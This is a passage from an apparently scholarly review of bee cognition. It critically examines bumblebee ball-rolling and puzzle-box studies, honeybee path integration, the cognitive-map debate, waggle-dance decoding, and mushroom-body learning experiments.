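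Kovac gives 16 of 22 as the result of the whole study, but Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports it for the test with one barrier. In that test a bee had to find the flower, go back for the ball, bring it through the opening and put it in the pit. The sight of the flower could have guided the last part of the journey but not the first.

Adding more barriers was meant to close that gap, but bees with a flower to reach did not clearly outperform the control bees, which the dataset describes as having no flower in the arena. The dataset counts a success when the ball reaches the final compartment. Courthouse News treats the fact that some bees rolled the ball without a reward as a sign that immediate reinforcement was not driving them. That is a fair inference, but the same fact also supports the idea that bees move balls through openings for no further purpose.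 A small experiment can miss a real difference, but this test provides no positive evidence that the bees were aiming at the flower.

The two-compartment test is better at ruling out aimless rolling, which should take the ball to the wrong side as often as the right one. Each bee first saw the flower above one compartment, then had to move the ball from a place where it could see neither. If every bee had picked a side at random, 23 or more of 30 would be right in only about one in 400 experiments.

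However, seven of the 23 successful bees took the ball to the wrong compartment first and then corrected themselves. This is trial and error within a single test, and a bee that keeps trying until it finds the flower will succeed more than half the time without knowing where the flower is. The first choice is more informative, but the share of correct first choices depends on what the seven bees that failed did. If they all took the ball to the wrong side, as the dataset's coding of failures suggests, only 16 of 30 first choices were correct, about what guessing would produce. If they never took the ball to either side, the figure is 16 of 23, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about once in 20 experiments.

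The bees could also go and look at the hidden flower. Bhambore and colleagues recorded how often each bee looked at either compartment before and between its movements of the ball, and whether its last look before moving the ball was on the flower's side. A bee could check where the flower was, walk back and start pushing. It would then need to remember the place only briefly, about as long as the honeybees in the matching experiments had to remember a sample. Remembering a place while handling an object elsewhere would still be impressive, and it would be more than following a visible target. Other researchers should be able to use the recorded paths of bee and ball to test whether a bee's last look predicted where it took the ball.

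### How spontaneous the solution was

The dataset lists, as part of the pre-training, an interaction in which bees "displaced the ball to access reward". Prisco also describes the bees pushing the ball off the flower and drinking in the second stage. University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* quotes Bhambore as saying that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball", but it is more accurate where it says that nobody trained them to move the ball underneath the flower.

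The difference changes what the bees had to invent. They had already earned sugar by pushing this ball in the presence of this flower, but they had not moved a ball towards a flower, put one in a pit or used one as a step. In training they had needed to separate the ball from the flower, whereas in the test they had to bring them together. A habit of pushing the ball away from blue would have led them in the wrong direction, but a looser habit of pushing the ball about whenever they wanted what the blue ring offered would have helped. The ball would eventually drop into a pit, and if it was the right one, a bee drawn to the blue ring would climb the ball because that was the way up.

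Comparing the three groups cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Bees in the second group had not learned that balls move, but they had also never been rewarded for pushing one or had a chance to get over their fear of a new object. Loukola told Prisco that the pre-training was partly meant to remove that fear. A better comparison group would have met the ball, found it harmless and seen it move, but never been rewarded for moving it. The team plans another useful test, in which bees would be offered several objects, only some of which would work as a step. A bee with a general habit of pushing things would try the useless objects as often as the useful ones.

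Bhambore told Prisco that the bees solved the task "without any trial and error", but Loukola told Michigan Public that some bees "needed more time and made more errors" before they solved it. Each bee had only one test, so the bees can't have improved slowly over many rewarded trials, which is how most laboratory bees learn. But a bee could still have spent a quarter of an hour making attempts until one worked.

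Bhambore told Kovac that a very few bees ignored the ball, hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there. The team could not count them as successes and left them out of the paper, so the success rate measures use of the ball and not every way of getting at the food. The anecdote is weak evidence of planning, since a bee that wants a flower will climb towards it.

### The dispute over insight

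Köhler called what his chimpanzees did insight, which is usually taken to mean grasping how a problem works and then acting on it, instead of finding the answer by chance. Psychologists have argued about it ever since, mainly because an animal can have learned more of the answer beforehand than an observer realises. In 1984 Robert Epstein and co-workers trained pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb on a fixed box and peck a small toy banana. When the birds later found the banana out of reach and the box some way off, they looked from one to the other, pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Birds that had learned to push the box, but not towards a target, did not solve the problem.

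The bumblebees had much less help than the successful pigeons, since nobody trained them to aim the ball or climb it. But the pigeon experiment shows that joining two trained habits can produce a pause followed by a smooth sequence, the same kind of behaviour that looks like insight in the bees. The Finnish researchers acknowledge that they did not track gaze or posture closely enough to identify a moment when a bee might have understood the problem.

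Scientists outside the team differ in how much they think the result shows. Lars Chittka of Queen Mary University of London, a long-standing collaborator of Loukola's, compares the bees to a person who sees that a lightbulb needs changing and goes to another room for a ladder. James Nieh of the University of California San Diego draws the narrower conclusion that bees can remember a hidden goal and move an object in relation to it. Nieh's conclusion is closer to the evidence, though it too depends heavily on the two-compartment test. Loukola says the work does not imply humanlike reasoning, and the paper avoids calling the ball a tool.

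Many bumblebees seem able to use two recent experiences to solve a new problem within minutes the first time they face it, even though neither experience was practice for it. Nobody had rewarded or demonstrated the solution, so the bees did solve a problem they weren't trained on. We don't yet know whether they foresaw the solution.

### Inventing and copying

Untrained bees did far less well in earlier experiments. In 2016 Sylvain Alem, Chittka and co-workers put blue artificial flowers under a transparent sheet with a string attached, so a bee had to pull the string to reach the sugar. Only two of 110 untrained bees succeeded. More than half of another group learned when the researchers trained them in small steps, and about 60 per cent of bees that had watched a trained bee from behind a screen could do it when tested. In whole colonies, the skill spread from one trained bee to most of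 the foragers.

The string experiment also tested for insight. Each tug on a straight string visibly brings the flower nearer. When the researchers coiled the string so that the first tugs did not move the flower, untrained bees failed. Alem and colleagues concluded that string pulling came from association and trial and error. The barriers in the ball experiment were meant to rule out the same explanation based on visual feedback, which is why their mixed results matter.

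Bumblebees can also improve on what they have watched. Live Science's *Goal! Ball-Rolling Bees Score Big Science Wins* describes how, in 2017, Loukola and co-workers trained bumblebees to move a ball to the centre of a platform for sugar, at first showing them how with a plastic bee on a rod. Bees that had watched another bee were more likely to learn the task, and learned it faster, than bees that had to work it out alone. The demonstrators always moved the furthest of three balls, because the researchers had glued down the other two when training them. Observers watched three times and were then tested alone with balls that all moved. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning*, they moved the closest ball rather than the furthest.

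PBS's *bees can use tools and train other bees to use them too* reports that the observer bees also used a black ball after seeing a yellow one. So they had learned something like "a ball in the centre brings sugar", rather than memorising one ball and one route. The researchers describe the shorter route as an improvement on what the observers saw, and it was, but a bee could find it without comparing routes, just by starting with the first ball it meets.

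Puzzle-box experiments show a limit to what bumblebees work out on their own. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle box solutions via social learning*, Alice Bridges and colleagues (2023) used a box with a lid that a bee could turn by pushing either a red or a blue tab. Some bees without a demonstrator opened it, although much less often than bees in colonies that had one. In a 2024 study, the team added a step. A blue tab now blocked the red one, so a bee had to push the blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push the red tab and reach the sugar. No bee opened this box unaided, even in colonies that had access to it for up to 24 days.

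Demonstrators also failed to learn the sequence until the researchers added a temporary reward after the first step. Five of 15 observers then learned the whole sequence by accompanying a trained demonstrator, without ever receiving sugar for the first step.

Although no bumblebee invented the sequence in 24 days, a rare inventor might appear in a larger sample, as happened with the strings. Loukola also suggested after the 2017 experiment that bees may have abilities they use only under pressure from their environment. Still, the contrast with the 2026 result is large. The number of steps does not explain it, because moving a ball and then climbing it is also a sequence with sugar only at the end. The bees' existing habits and training are a likelier explanation. Bumblebees roll balls readily, and the successful ones had already been rewarded for it. Neither habit nor training gave them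 a reason to push the blue tab, and pushing it produced no food to reinforce the attempt.

Individual bumblebees seem able to recombine actions they already perform, but much less able to discover an action that is rewarded only later. Copying partly makes up for this, since one bee's solution can spread through a colony. In the wild, though, bumblebee colonies in temperate climates last a single season and only the new queens survive, so a technique known only to workers would die with them. Honeybee colonies live through the winter with overlapping generations of workers, and young honeybees learn from older ones, notably how to dance accurately. If honeybees make such discoveries, these are therefore more likely to outlast the bees that made them.

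## Tracking bees in the field and hive: spatial memory and the dance

Honeybee foragers have to remember places hundreds or thousands of metres from the hive, whereas the bumblebees in the ball experiment had to remember a flower a few centimetres away. Researchers study what a honeybee knows about these distant places by tracking individual bees across open country with radar and filming their dances in glass-walled hives.

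### Keeping track of position

After a series of learning flights near the hive, a honeybee begins making long trips and must find its way back from each one. One method is path integration, in which the bee keeps a running estimate of its position by adding up the direction and distance of each stretch of travel.

The bee uses the sun as a compass. *Large Scale Homing in Honeybees* describes how detectors at the upper rim of each eye also respond to polarised skylight, which forms a pattern around the sun. Because the sun moves during the day, the bee corrects its compass with an internal clock. It estimates distance from optic flow, the movement of the scene across its eyes. According to *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects*, the brain must add up the signals of motion-sensitive cells over seconds or minutes while continually accounting for the direction of travel.

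Suppose a bee flies 60 metres east, 50 metres north and another 40 metres east. A stretch of length d at bearing θ, measured clockwise from north, adds d·sin θ to the bee's eastward position and d·cos θ to its northward position. After the whole trip,

x = Σ d·sin θ and y = Σ d·cos θ

Here x is 100 metres and y is 50 metres, so the hive is 100 metres west and 50 metres south of the bee. The home vector, the direction and distance from the bee to its home, is √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres, long and has a bearing of about 243 degrees, between south-west and west.

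This sum does not use landmarks, so a bee can rely on it over unfamiliar ground. But errors build up with each stretch, and the sum does not change if somebody carries the bee elsewhere in a dark box.

Optic flow can also mislead the bee, because nearby surfaces move across the eye faster than distant ones. After flying 6 metres through a narrow tunnel with finely patterned walls, bees dance as if they had flown several hundred metres. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues used such tunnels in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025). The clearest evidence for path integration comes from walking insects such as desert ants. In a review earlier that year, Egelhaaf and Lindemann called it an open question whether flying bees use path integration to take shortcuts.

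Hadjitofi and colleagues trained bees to visit a feeder at the end of a 12.4-metre tunnel. They then caught trained bees leaving the hive and released them into a 2-metre tunnel that pointed up to 45 degrees away from the correct direction. A camera below the exit filmed which way each bee turned. The bees left the camera's view after 0.8 seconds on average, so they had little time to look at the landscape. As a group, they turned towards where the feeder should have been, though individual directions varied widely.

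After a 45-degree detour, a bee that resumed its original compass direction would turn back by 45 degrees, while one heading for the feeder's location would turn back by 52 degrees. The bees' turns varied too much to distinguish the two. Some bees flew several different detours, and their paths seemed to converge on one spot, as path integration predicts. Longer or sharper detours would make a better test, but bees often refused detours of 60 degrees or more.

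### A circuit for the home vector

In 2017 Thomas Stone, Barbara Webb, Stanley Heinze and co-workers proposed that the central complex computes the home vector. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes their model. The TB1 neurons represent the bee's heading. They form eight columns on each side of the brain, and neighboring columns represent directions 45 degrees apart. Activity rises and falls smoothly across the columns, and its peak moves as the bee turns.

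The CPU4 neurons combine this heading signal with a speed signal from optic flow. Each column accumulates the distance that the bee has travelled in that column's direction. For a column with direction φ, the total is

m(φ) = Σ d·cos(θ − φ)

where d and θ are again the length and bearing of each stretch. For the bee 100 metres east and 50 metres north of the hive, the eight totals are:

| Direction of column | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
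|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored total, in metres | 50 | 106 | 100 | 35 | −50 | −106 | −100 | −35 |

These values lie on a wave with a height of 112 metres and a peak at 63 degrees, the direction from the hive to the bee. Home is in the opposite direction, at 243 degrees. Real neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so they would have to represent the negative totals as activity below a resting level.

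The model steers by comparing the stored wave with two copies of the current heading, one shifted left and one shifted right, and turning towards the better match. The wave flattens as the bee approaches the hive. The heading and speed signals in this model come from recordings in bees, but the memory that accumulates distance is a hypothesis.

With a few additions, the same circuit can find food. In *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) showed in simulation that an insect could store the vector to a food source, recall it later and compare it with its current position. If one food source is 300 metres north of the hive and another is 300 metres east, subtracting the first vector from the second gives a direct course from the first to the second, 424 metres to the south-east. The insect needs no memory of the land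 in between, so taking a new shortcut does not by itself prove that an animal has a map.

### Releasing bees in unexpected places

Researchers can defeat path integration by catching a bee and carrying it in the dark to a new place. They then follow its flight with harmonic radar. The bee carries a wire antenna that weighs 10.5 milligrams, about a tenth of the bee's weight. The antenna returns the radar signal at twice its frequency, so the radar can distinguish the bee from echoes off the ground and plants. The radar in the experiments described here has a range of just under a kilometre and records a position every three seconds.

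Menzel, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory*, used this method with bees they caught leaving the hive or a feeder. Some had foraged at the feeder, and others had only followed a dance for it. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* reports that a trained forager caught as it was about to fly home from the feeder first flies, after release, the direction and distance that would have taken it home from there. It then searches in loops and finally flies straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, although it can see neither when it sets off.

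The straight flights began on all sides of the hive. Menzel and colleagues concluded that bees can set a course from anywhere in their familiar area and choose between at least two goals, and they called the memory behind this "map-like". Most investigators would set a stricter standard for a cognitive map. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, such a map must place many locations in one coordinate system, so that the animal can compute a path between any two of them.

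Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built a network model without a cognitive map. The simulated insect stores separate memories of landmarks and uses path integration. In this account, a displaced bee recognises a landmark, recalls the home vector it once learned there, and follows it. If it recognises two landmarks, it averages their home vectors, which may produce a new route.

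Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) tested this account in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* by anaesthetising some bees for six hours. This delayed the bees' internal clocks, so they misjudged compass directions from the sun. A home vector that depends on the sun should then point the wrong way at every landmark. Control bees spent the same six hours in a dark container without the anaesthetic.

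In the first experiment, the release site was in an open field where the skyline rose no more than 2 degrees above the horizon, about the limit of what a bee can see. In the second, the bees could see a long row of bushes they knew from their route to the feeder.

| | Open field, clock shifted | Open field, control | Bushes visible, clock shifted | Bushes visible, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first direction | 24° | 322° | 276° | 271° |
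| Bees that returned | 19 of 24 | 11 of 13 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| Average time after the first flight | 154 s | 140 s | 173 s | 95 s |
| Average distance after the first flight | 1,687 m | 1,452 m | 948 m | 772 m |

In the open field, the clock shift turned the bees' first flight by 62 degrees, as expected if they were using a sun compass. But after the shifted bees found that this course did not lead home, they returned about as often and as quickly as the others, so they must have used something other than the sun for the last part of the journey. Where the bees could see the bushes, the clock shift made no clear difference even to their first direction.

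The samples are small for a conclusion that depends on finding no difference. In the open field, the numbers of returning bees favoured "no effect" by 3.5 to 1 over a clock-shift effect of any size up to complete failure, but by only 1.05 to 1 over a reduction in the success rate of up to 20 per cent. The results are therefore evidence against a large effect, but they provide almost no evidence about a modest one.

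### Map or remembered views

Scientific American reported that Fred Dyer, who studies bee navigation at Michigan State University, accepted the results as good evidence against vector addition based on the sun, but not as evidence for a map. Later in 2014, Dyer and 12 other scientists published a sharper reply, *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014). They objected that Cheeseman and colleagues had considered only one alternative to a map and had ignored guidance by remembered views.

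A bee that navigates by views stores a panorama while facing the hive. At a nearby place, it turns until the scene best matches the stored one, then flies forward. It needs neither the sun nor a record of how places relate to each other. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline at the test site and compared views by rotating one image against another in 2-degree steps. The mismatch was smallest when the view from the release site faced roughly towards the hive.

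They also suggested that the anaesthetic might have erased the home vector instead of shifting the clock. They thought no clock shift was needed to explain why at least eight of the 24 shifted bees in the open field had first flown in the direction of the feeder they knew.

The reconstruction is less damaging than it first appears, because it covers the two release sites from which the bees could see the bushes, and Cheeseman and colleagues had already accepted that a simple association with the bushes might explain those flights. The open-field flights are stronger evidence for a map, since the skyline there gave the bees almost nothing to match. But bees also see the ground, where patches of different grass and clover form patterns, and nobody had measured how much these patterns guide them. Cheeseman's team replied in the same issue of the journal that a map remained the best interpretation.

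In *The cognitive map debate in insects*, Dhein (2023) traces the disagreement through the history of research on animal behaviour. Defenders of the map, notably Randolf Menzel, combined field experiments with laboratory work on honeybee learning. Their opponents worked largely with ants and built computer models of simple navigation rules. Each side can usually explain the other's results in its own terms.

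*The internal maps of insects* comes closest to a middle position. It describes a "base model" of path integration, stored vectors and remembered views that accounts for a wide range of behaviour without requiring the insect to know how places are connected. Some evidence does not fully fit this model. Honeybees that have followed a dance can fly to places they have never visited. These flights should be the hardest cases for the model, because the bees cannot have stored a view of the goal or a vector from their own trips there.

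### How the dance codes direction and distance

A returning forager dances on the vertical comb in the dark hive. It runs straight ahead while waggling its body, circles back to the start, runs again and circles back on the other side. The angle of the waggle run from vertical gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, with straight up standing for the sun's direction:

dance angle = bearing of food − bearing of sun

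If the sun is at a compass bearing of 150 degrees and the food is at 190, the waggle run points 40 degrees clockwise of vertical. A nestmate that leaves at once must fly with the sun 40 degrees to its left. When the sun has moved to 165 degrees, the waggle run for the same food points 25 degrees clockwise of vertical. The sun's bearing can change by more than 40 degrees in an hour, so followers must convert the angle into a compass direction that stays valid during the flight.

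The duration of the waggle run signals the distance to the food. *Large Scale Homing in Honeybees* notes that a forager that has had to fly around a hill still signals the straight line to the food, which is good evidence that it has added up the parts of its flight. But the distance it signals is based on optic flow, so it is reliable only if the follower flies over similar terrain.

Individual dances are imprecise. Hadjitofi and colleagues filmed 24 foragers, and nearly all made at least one or two waggle runs more than 60 degrees off. The foragers that flew most accurately out of the detour tunnel did not dance more precisely than the others. Followers can reduce the error by averaging several runs.

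In the dark, a follower probably senses the dancer's angle by touch, from the way the dancer's body pushes the follower's antennae aside. Hadjitofi and colleagues had complete video of six recruits' antennae during every waggle run the recruits followed. They fed the antennal positions into a model of a circuit in the central complex, which combined them with the follower's own angle to gravity. The six later flew in directions within the range of the model's predictions, and these directions often matched the predictions better than they matched the dancer's measured angle. Six bees are too few to establish the mechanism, but the method lets researchers estimate what a follower has understood before it leaves the hive.

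For decades, critics doubted that recruits used the dance's code, since scent could also lead them to food. Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, tracked recruits with radar. The recruits flew roughly the direction and distance the dance indicated, then began to search. Recruits released at a different place flew the same course from there, which took them away from the feeder, so scent from the feeder cannot explain their course.

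### Flying to a place known only from a dance

The flights of Riley's displaced recruits suggest that a dance is simply an instruction, such as "fly 400 metres north-east". In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at what recruits do after carrying out the instruction. Their dancers advertised an unscented feeder 384 metres from the hive at a bearing of 60 degrees. The researchers caught recruits leaving the hive, none of which had ever fed there, and released them at the hive or at one of five other sites. They tested 369 recruits, including bees from a distant hive that did not know the area.

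Many displaced recruits searched away from the "virtual feeder", the spot where the danced course would end if it started from the release site. If the dance were only an instruction, they should have searched around that spot. At the five release sites, 17, 28, 45, 69 and 94 per cent of recruits came closer to the real feeder than to the virtual one. More than half the bees in every displaced group made at least one clear run towards the real feeder, compared with 82 per cent of bees released at the hive. None of the displaced bees landed on it, but only three of the 47 bees released at the hive did.

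Wang and colleagues concluded that recruits translate the danced vector into a place on a map, but the positions of the release sites leave some doubt. The three highest percentages come from sites east of the feeder, where the feeder and the hive both lay to the west. A bee that had begun to drift home could therefore have approached the feeder without knowing the feeder's location. The team excluded the final straight flights home, but the search flights before them may include shorter stretches toward the hive.

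The bees from the distant hive show how often such runs occur by chance. At one site, none of them made a clear run towards the feeder, but at another, 38 per cent did. This makes "more than half" less impressive, although a difference remains.

Even if recruits do head for the real feeder, they may not need a complete map. Suppose a displaced bee recognises a landmark 400 metres east of the hive and recalls the home vector it learned there. The dance indicated food 333 metres east and 192 metres north of the hive. By adding the two vectors, the bee could calculate that the food is 67 metres west and 192 metres north of the landmark, or 203 metres away at a bearing of 341 degrees. Cruse and Wehner's model does not make this calculation, so explaining the recruits' flights would still require a richer theory than theirs. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* treats such a "vector map" as an intermediate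 form, with several fixed points and vectors but no common frame for the whole area.

In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (2024), Patel, Roberts and colleagues studied bumblebees that walked between nest and food in a small arena. The bees stored several vectors in long-term memory and recalled them at a familiar location to get home, and the researchers regard both abilities as requirements for a vector-based map. After another group published a critique, Patel and colleagues maintained in *Reply to Zhang et al* (2025) that parallel vector memories are necessary to explain all the behaviour. These experiments tested homing on foot and do not show that honeybees combine vectors in flight.

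Menzel himself has also come to describe the map as less like a printed chart. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, Menzel (2023) proposes that it is a network of remembered aerial pictures, each tied to compass directions and a geographical position. On this view, a bee that follows a dance recalls the pictures that belong to the route it indicates, so the bee should have expectations about the landscape before it takes off.

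Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, tested that prediction. Their dancers flew north from the hive along a gravel road. The team released recruits at the hive, beside a similar road, or on open grass only 185 metres from the similar-road site. All 21 bees released at the hive made the initial straight flight, as did 19 of 24 at the similar road and 12 of 21 on the grass. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. In the search that followed, though, bees released at the similar road flew straighter than those released on the grass and stayed mainly along the roads.

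To check whether bees follow any road they see, the researchers reanalysed flights of recruits from a distant hive, released at the same spot beside the road. These bees did not follow it, which argues against an inborn habit, but they were in unfamiliar country and hardly flew anywhere. Local bees offer a closer comparison, but their results are less clear. Those that had followed dances for a different feeder, which the dancers reached by flying over grass, also searched partly along the road when released there. The researchers point out that this other feeder was itself beside the road. At a second roadside site, bees recruited to that feeder stayed near the release point.

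The results of the two studies are hard to explain if the dance is only a flying instruction. Recruits notice that the landscape is wrong and change their flight, so they combine information from the dance with what they already know. It is much less certain that this knowledge takes the form of a map. A decisive experiment would place the real feeder, the virtual feeder and the hive in clearly different directions from every release site, and would measure what the bees can see along the way.

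### Learning to dance accurately

Young honeybees normally follow many dances before they perform their own. In a study reported in 2023, Shihao Dong, Tao Lin, James Nieh and Ken Tan set up colonies of only newly emerged workers, so the first foragers had no experienced dancers to follow, and compared them with colonies of mixed ages.

Bees with no older dancers to follow still performed recognisable waggle dances, so bees do not have to learn the basic movement from others. But their first dances were disorderly, with larger errors in direction and distance. After some weeks of foraging and dancing, they signalled direction more accurately but still signalled distances that were too long. Bees that could follow experienced dancers before their first dance did not have this problem.

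Practice therefore seems to be enough to correct direction, while the distance code depends on early experience with other dancers. This may be because optic flow varies with the landscape, so a colony benefits if its members share a local scale. However, the colonies of young bees also had no older foragers to supply food, so some workers had to start foraging early, and early foragers may develop differently. The experiment shows that growing up without experienced dancers has a lasting effect, but it shows less clearly what young bees learn from them.

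### Choosing between a dance and a memory

Most bees that follow a dance already know somewhere to forage. In 2008 Christoph Grüter, Sol Balbuena and Walter Farina studied followers that recognised the food scent on a dancer from a place they had visited themselves. These bees returned to their own place in 93 per cent of cases, even after following the dance closely. They had learned from the scent that a familiar kind of flower was producing again, and their own memory of where to find it was more reliable than the dance.

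The current value of food affects both sides of this choice. A forager that finds rich nectar repeats its waggle run more often, so more nestmates can follow it and each can average more runs. A forager whose flowers have stopped yielding food stops dancing for them, and after some unrewarded visits it becomes more likely to follow other bees' dances to new places.

*Navigation outside of the box* describes experiments that used radar to track how bees weigh their own memory against information from a dance. The bees knew one feeding place from their own visits and another only from a dance. Their choices depended on the distance and angle between the two places, rather than on a fixed rule such as always trusting the dance. Some bees flew directly from one place to the other without returning to the hive, and how often they did so depended on how much effort the flight took.

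A bee that has flown from the hive under its own power can calculate such a shortcut through path integration, subtracting one food vector from the other, so these flights do not settle the argument about maps. They do show that the bee remembers the old location while it tries the new one, and can still check the feeder it knew before if the place indicated by the dance is empty.

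## Recording from and silencing parts of the bee brain

Nobody can yet record from single neurons in a bee flying across open country. Researchers mostly study how the honeybee's brain learns by using proboscis extension conditioning, in which a restrained bee learns to extend its tongue when it smells an odour that predicts sugar.

### How a restrained bee learns

In *GABAergic feedback signaling into the calyces of the mushroom bodies*, Boitard, Devaud and colleagues (2015) caught foragers at the hive entrance in the morning and cooled them on ice until they stopped moving. They secured each bee in a small metal tube that left only the antennae and mouthparts free. Because they planned to inject drugs, they cut a window in the head, then put the piece back to keep the brain from drying out. They gave each bee a small meal and let it rest in the dark for three hours.

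Each training trial lasted 40 seconds. The bee sat in a stream of clean air for 15 seconds, and then the air carried an odour for 4 seconds. Three seconds after the odour began, a researcher touched both antennae with a toothpick soaked in sugar solution. According to Giurfa (2012), this delay produces the best memory. Trials were 8 minutes apart.

An untrained bee does not respond to the odour, so a bee that extends its tongue before the toothpick arrives has learned to expect sugar. In each trial a bee either responds or does not, so researchers usually report the percentage of bees that responded. When the tongue must stay still, they can record from the muscle that extends it.

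The bee's head is held still, so a researcher can insert an electrode, film the brain through a microscope or inject a drug at a known moment before or after training. But researchers can study only a very narrow range of behaviour this way, because the bee cannot inspect a display, fly to a feeder or choose a route.

### Cooling and imaging the odour pathway

*Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* summarises experiments from the 1970s in which Randolf Menzel, Jochen Erber and co-workers gave bees a single pairing of odour and sugar, then chilled one small part of the brain. Cooling the antennal lobes, the first stage of odour processing, erased the memory if done within a minute of the pairing. Cooling the mushroom bodies still erased it when done 5 to 7 minutes after the pairing. Cooling the lateral horn, another region that receives odour signals, had no effect.

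The memory therefore depends on different structures at different times. This does not show that the memory moves between them, because cooling interrupts whatever a structure is doing, and a structure can be necessary for stabilising a memory without storing it.

Researchers use calcium imaging to see what changes during learning. They load neurons with a dye that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active cell. In an untrained bee, each odour activates its own pattern of glomeruli in the antennal lobe. The pattern for a given odour is much the same on both sides of the brain and from one bee to the next.

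Training changes these patterns. After bees had learned that odour A brought sugar and odour B did not, A activated the glomeruli more strongly and the two patterns became less alike. In a later experiment, the patterns were less alike 2 to 5 hours after training in the bees that had learned, but had not changed in this way in the bees that hadn't. All these bees had smelled the same odours and received the same sugar, so exposure alone cannot explain the change.

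Learning also changes the brief, sparse responses of the Kenyon cells. Repeating an odour without sugar weakens their response, while pairing the odour with sugar prolongs it. After training, the response to the rewarded odour recovered and the response to the unrewarded one fell further. The pattern of active cells also changed more for the unrewarded odour, so the bee's brain evidently registered the absence of sugar as well as its presence.

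In *Neural Correlates of Odor Learning in the Presynaptic Microglomerular Circuitry*, Haenicke, Yamagata and colleagues (2018) recorded brain activity and behaviour in the same bees during learning. They filmed the endings of the projection neurons, which carry odour signals into the mushroom body. The size of the change in neural activity for the rewarded odour correlated with the bee's learned behavioural response, but the size of the change for the unrewarded odour did not. This correlation makes the endings worth testing, but a researcher has to silence them to find out whether the bee needs them.

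### Anaesthetising the mushroom bodies

One theory of how animals learn negative patterning, in which odours A and B bring sugar but the mixture AB does not, is the unique-cue theory. It treats the mixture as its two parts plus something extra:

V(AB) = V(A) + V(B) + V(u)

Here V is the amount of reward the animal expects, and u is a cue that exists only in the mixture. If A and B are each worth 1, the value of u must reach −2 for the bee to expect nothing from AB. This cue serves the same function as the extra unit that lets an artificial network solve the problem. Behavioural experiments with honeybees fit this theory better than the main alternative, in which the animal treats the mixture as a completely separate stimulus.

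Devaud, Papouin and colleagues (2015), in *Neural substrate for higher-order learning in an insect*, asked whether the mushroom bodies are necessary for this kind of learning. They injected procaine, a local anaesthetic, into the mushroom bodies on both sides of the brain and began training 20 minutes later. Control bees received salt solution instead. *Using local anaesthetics to block neuronal activity and map specific learning tasks* had already shown in cultured neurons that procaine reversibly blocks the sodium and potassium currents that produce a neuron's electrical spikes.

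| Task | Sugar after | No sugar after | Bees with anaesthetised mushroom bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple discrimination | A and B | Mixture CD | Learned as well as control bees |
| Negative patterning | A and B | Mixture AB | Did not learn |
| Positive patterning | Mixture AB | A and B | Did not learn |

Two comparisons narrow down why bees with anaesthetised mushroom bodies failed at negative patterning. Control bees had the same surgery and the same kind of injection but learned the task, so needle damage did not cause the failure. The simple discrimination, which also had two rewarded odours and an unrewarded mixture, rules out most effects of the drug on the bee as a whole. Bees with anaesthetised mushroom bodies learned it, so they could still smell the odours, taste the sugar, remember three stimuli, extend their tongues for two and hold back for the third. They failed only when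 the unrewarded mixture was made of the rewarded odours.

However, the two tasks also differ in how similar their odours are. The mixture AB smells something like A, whereas CD shares no ingredient with A or B. If procaine had made the bees slightly worse at telling odours apart, it could have ruined negative patterning without affecting the simple task. Devaud and colleagues report that the treated bees still distinguished odours, which makes this less likely, but better evidence comes from a task that uses no mixtures.

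In reversal learning, a bee first learns that odour A brings sugar and odour B does not, and then has to learn the opposite. Procaine in the mushroom bodies prevented bees from learning the reversal, but they could still learn a second discrimination between two new odours. The bees had already told the reversed odours apart, so an impaired sense of smell does not explain the failure. Reversal and patterning both involve ambiguity, because the same odour predicts sugar at one time or in one combination and not in another.

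The procaine results are harder to reconcile with the older cooling experiments, in which disturbing the mushroom bodies erased a simple odour memory. Training may explain the discrepancy, since the chilled bees had a single pairing and the anaesthetised bees had many. Timing may also matter, because procaine silenced the mushroom bodies before training began, leaving other pathways free to do the learning, while cooling interrupted a process already under way.

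The division between simple and ambiguous tasks may not extend to vision. In one experiment, bees could walk away from a light of one colour that was paired with electric shocks. When procaine silenced part of the mushroom bodies' output region, the bees no longer learned which colour to avoid, even though the task was unambiguous.

### Blocking inhibitory feedback

Each mushroom body has cup-shaped input regions called calyces and output regions called lobes. A cluster of about 110 neurons, called A3, provides the only known inhibitory feedback there. Its A3v neurons run from the lobes back to the calyces, and its A3d neurons connect the lobes with themselves. Both groups release GABA, a chemical that makes other neurons less active.

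Devaud and colleagues blocked the effect of GABA with another drug, picrotoxin. Bees that received it in the calyces kept responding to the unrewarded mixture, and so failed at negative patterning, but bees that received it in the lobes did not. The feedback from output to input therefore seems to let the bee suppress its response to AB while still responding to A and B.

Boitard and colleagues found the same division in reversal learning. About 85 per cent of their bees learned the first discrimination, and only those went on to the reversal phase. After 45 minutes' rest, 40 bees received picrotoxin in the calyces and 40 received salt solution. The bees given salt solution reversed their responses. Those given picrotoxin did not distinguish the two odours at the end of training or an hour later, so the drug had not merely slowed them down. Picrotoxin in the calyces did not stop bees from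 learning about two new odours, and picrotoxin in the lobes had no effect on reversal.

This is direct evidence about one kind of flexibility, the ability to change a response when a familiar cue no longer predicts food. The evidence that this ability depends on the A3v neurons in particular is only anatomical. Picrotoxin acts on every GABA receptor of its target type that it reaches, and nobody silenced those neurons alone.

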